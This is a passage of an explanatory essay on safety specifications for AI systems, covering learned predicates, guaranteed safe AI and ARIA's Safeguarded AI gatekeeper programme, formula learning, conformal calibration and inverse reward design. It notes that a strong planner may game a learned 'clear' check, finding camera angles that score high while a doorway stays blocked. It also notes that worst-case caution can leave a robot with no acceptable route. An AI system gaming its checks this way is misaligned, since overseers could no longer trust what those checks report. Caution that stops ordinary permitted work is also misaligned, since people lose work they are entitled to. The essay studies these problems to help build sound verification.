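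The effects of false positives and false negatives in a learned predicate also depend on its place in the formula. If the network that detects calls produces a false positive, the robot moves unnecessarily. If it misses a call, the rule never takes effect. For "clear", the dangerous error is a false positive. Engineers therefore can't make a level 4 specification cautious by biasing every network in the same direction. They have to work out which error is dangerous for each predicate, and a predicate that appears in several rules may need a different setting in each.

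Designers can sometimes avoid learned predicates by specifying the whole system instead of its parts. Engineers can define a collision in terms of positions in the world model and then ask whether the complete car avoids one, even though nobody can formally define what it means for a camera network to recognise a pedestrian correctly. This works if the harm is physical. For a chatbot that must not give harmful advice, the world model would have to predict what happens to people who follow the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring only that the system never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

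### The case against learned specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues object to learning the whole specification as a reward function for three reasons. Several reward functions usually fit the data, even when the data are unlimited (non-identifiability). Many learning methods are also very sensitive to their assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects their preferences. Finally, people usually can't read the learned reward function, so they can't audit it.

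These objections are weaker against learning one predicate than against learning a whole specification. Engineers can show people photographs and ask whether a doorway is clear, and most will give the same answer, but engineers can't do this for "everything that matters in a hospital". The third objection still applies to the predicate's network, and all three apply fully if the predicate is "harmful".

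Every specification also needs a world model, and critics have focused on that. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification that a proof applies to a model, not to the physical world. He thinks nobody can build a detailed enough model for the threats people worry about most, or measure the starting conditions well enough to use one.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, has defended the approach, and the paper contains the main replies to objections. It argues that a guarantee can include uncertainty about the world model, so doubts about the model weaken the guarantee instead of making it false. It also argues that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model usefully. Its third reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world,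 and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The last reply is partly persuasive, since explicit assumptions are easier to check, but writing an assumption down does not make it true. The second reply is weaker because a planner needs to predict only the results of the plan it has chosen, whereas a verifier has to cover every effect that the specification mentions, including those the planner never considered. Dickson's objection is also weaker in some cases than in others. Dalrymple and colleagues list, among the easier targets, computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. The world model for the computers is mostly a description of software, but for the synthesisers somebody still has to say which DNA sequences are dangerous.

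### ARIA changes course

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build support for a rule that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

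Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, explains two changes. AI progressed faster than expected, so ARIA cancelled the technical area on machine learning and moved the £18 million reserved for fine-tuning models into tools for modelling and verification. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, and the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where AI makes both attack and verification cheaper.

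The tools are meant for large numbers of AI agents that write models, specifications and proofs in parallel. Some of these proofs will use neural certificates, which are learned functions, such as barrier functions, that show a system is safe if they satisfy certain conditions. Training can find a candidate certificate for a system too complicated for an engineer to write one by hand, and a small, trusted program then checks it. A bad certificate fails the check, so nobody relies on it. A learned predicate such as "clear" cannot be checked this way, because no program can compare it with what people meant.

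Ammann concludes that as proof search scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. For example, if there is a 2% chance that the proof is wrong and, independently, a 10% chance that the specification misses a serious harm, the chance of at least one error is 11.8%. Reducing the chance of a wrong proof to 0.01% lowers the total only to about 10%, and nearly all of that remaining risk comes from the specification, which people have to read and judge.

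ARIA therefore also funds ways to help people state what they want, find hidden assumptions and examine edge cases. Another strand is about how groups who disagree about acceptable risk could settle on a specification. Ammann lists as an open question how much the programme can gain from AI agents, since that still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are.

### Learning a formula that people can read

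One way to combine the approaches is to have an algorithm write the rule and people approve it. Engineers collect recordings that staff have marked as acceptable or unacceptable, and the algorithm looks for a formula that is true of every acceptable recording and false of every unacceptable one. Daniel Neider and Ivan Gavran published a method in 2018 that finds the smallest such formula in linear temporal logic. Shorter formulas are easier to read and less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

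It can also produce the wrong rule. Here are three recordings of the hospital robot at a doorway:

| Recording | Staff verdict |
|---|---|
| No call; the robot waits in the doorway and later leaves | Acceptable |
| A call; the robot leaves after 10 seconds | Acceptable |
| A call; the robot stays until the recording ends | Unacceptable |

The intended rule, that the robot must clear the doorway within 30 seconds of a call, fits all three. So does "F clear", which requires only that the robot be out of the doorway at some point. The shorter formula is selected, and it allows the robot to block a resuscitation team for an hour as long as it eventually leaves.

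This error is visible, unlike one in a neural network. An engineer who reads "eventually clear" may well ask how soon. But people often misjudge formulas, so it helps to show them a case on which two candidate formulas differ, as the online logic tutor does. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could generate such cases. For example, if staff reject a robot that leaves five minutes after a call, that rules out the shorter formula.

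Like a safety critic, the method needs examples of unsafe behavior. Without them, the smallest formula that fits is "true", which permits everything. If the algorithm requires a perfect fit, it may produce a convoluted rule to account for one nurse's labeling mistake. The formula, like any learned cost, can also use only the quantities in its data. If a harm depends on anything else, an auditor has to notice that the rule is missing, just as the author of a hand-written specification would.

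### Calibrating a learned predicate

Engineers can instead keep the written rule and measure how far they can trust the network the rule depends on. Conformal prediction is a standard statistical method for this. For the doorway rule, they might collect 199 images in which the robot really is blocking a doorway and record the network's "clear" score for each one. The robot may then treat a doorway as clear only if its score is above the tenth-highest of these.

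If a new image of a blocked doorway comes from the same mix of situations, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 200. The probability that it ranks in the top ten, and so wrongly passes as clear, is 10/200, or 5%. This holds however inaccurate the network is, but a poor network gets a high threshold, so the robot often fails to recognise that a doorway is clear and moves further than it needs to.

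The 5% applies to one image, but the robot has 30 seconds to get clear under the rule. If it checks once a second and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false "clear" is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. The engineers can make the guarantee cover the whole episode by calibrating on 199 recordings of 30 seconds each. They take the highest score in each recording and set the threshold at the tenth-highest of those scores. If a proof separately shows that the controller obeys the rule with a probability of at least 99% when the predicate is right, the robot will obey the real rule in at least 94% of such episodes.

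A stricter guarantee needs more data. To limit false "clear" verdicts to one in 1,000, the engineers need at least 999 recordings of blocked doorways.

The average can also hide a dangerous group of cases. If a tenth of the blocked doorways occur at night, the network could miss half of those, catch all the others, and still meet the 5% limit. Engineers can calibrate night and day separately, but only if they suspect the difference matters.

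The most serious weakness is the assumption that new cases resemble the old ones. Once the robot benefits from a "clear" rating, a strong planner may find parking positions or camera angles that produce high scores while the doorway stays blocked. The calibration images did not come from such a search, so the 5% no longer holds. Engineers can recalibrate on images from the new planner, but they must repeat this whenever the planner improves. Calibration also doesn't correct the labels. If the staff who labelled the images counted a doorway as clear when a person could squeeze past, a statistically correct threshold will still accept doorways that a gurney can't get through.

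### Treating the written objective as evidence

A specification can omit a possible hazard because it is harmless or because the designers never thought of it. Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues introduced in 2017, is meant to distinguish these cases. The robot treats the written objective as evidence of what the designers wanted, not as a literal statement of it, and interprets that evidence in light of the environment they had in mind when they wrote it.

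The method assumes that designers tend to write objectives that work well in their test environment. The probability that they write w̃ when they really want w is

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the true value, judged by w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the test environment, and β measures how careful the designers are. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w.

Suppose the designers wrote an objective with no penalty for wet floors. The robot starts by treating a true penalty of 0 and a true penalty of 10 for crossing a wet floor as equally likely. The route through the showers saves time worth 8 points. The robot's conclusion should depend on where the designers tested it.

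If the test ward had no wet floors, a penalty would not have changed the robot's behaviour there, so its absence is no evidence about whether wet floors are dangerous, and the probability of danger stays at 50%. If the shortest route in the test ward crossed a wet floor, designers who knew it was dangerous would have seen the robot cross it, for a true value of 8 − 10 = −2. A penalty would have made the robot take a detour worth 0, so with β = 1 these designers would have left the penalty out only about 12% of the time. Designers who knew the floor was harmless would almost always have left it out. The probability of danger therefore falls to about 11%.

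Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the showers. At 50%, the average value of crossing is 8 − 5 = 3, compared with 0 for the detour, so a robot that maximises the average still crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst of the plausible objectives instead. The worst case for crossing is −2, so the robot takes the detour. In their simulated grid world, the robot met lava after designers had written its reward for terrain without any. The cautious robot entered the lava much less often than one that took the reward literally.

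Unlike most written specifications, the approach errs towards caution where the designers had no chance to notice a problem. But this caution can stop a robot from doing its job. A new carpet, a Christmas tree and a visiting school class are all absent from the test ward, and if the robot assumes each might be as bad as lava, it may find no acceptable route. Someone has to decide how improbable a danger must be before the robot ignores it. If the robot plans strictly for the worst case, even the 11% would keep it off a wet floor permanently.

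The inference errs toward too little caution when the hazard was present in testing and nobody recognised it. If the robot regularly waited in doorways in the test ward and the designers did not object, the method treats this as evidence that they don't mind. But they may have tested only on a quiet afternoon, when no gurney came through. Inverse reward design is also limited to the features in its list. If the list has floor types but no doorways, the robot has no uncertainty about doorways that would make it cautious there.

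A robot that is unsure can also ask a person. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a related method, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the task as a game in which the person and the machine share one reward but only the person knows what it is. The best strategies include the machine asking questions and the person teaching it. A hospital robot that stops at the showers and sends a porter a photograph would take a minute of the porter's time on the first day, and perhaps none after that. It would send a photograph of the doorway only if doorways were among the things it could be unsure about.
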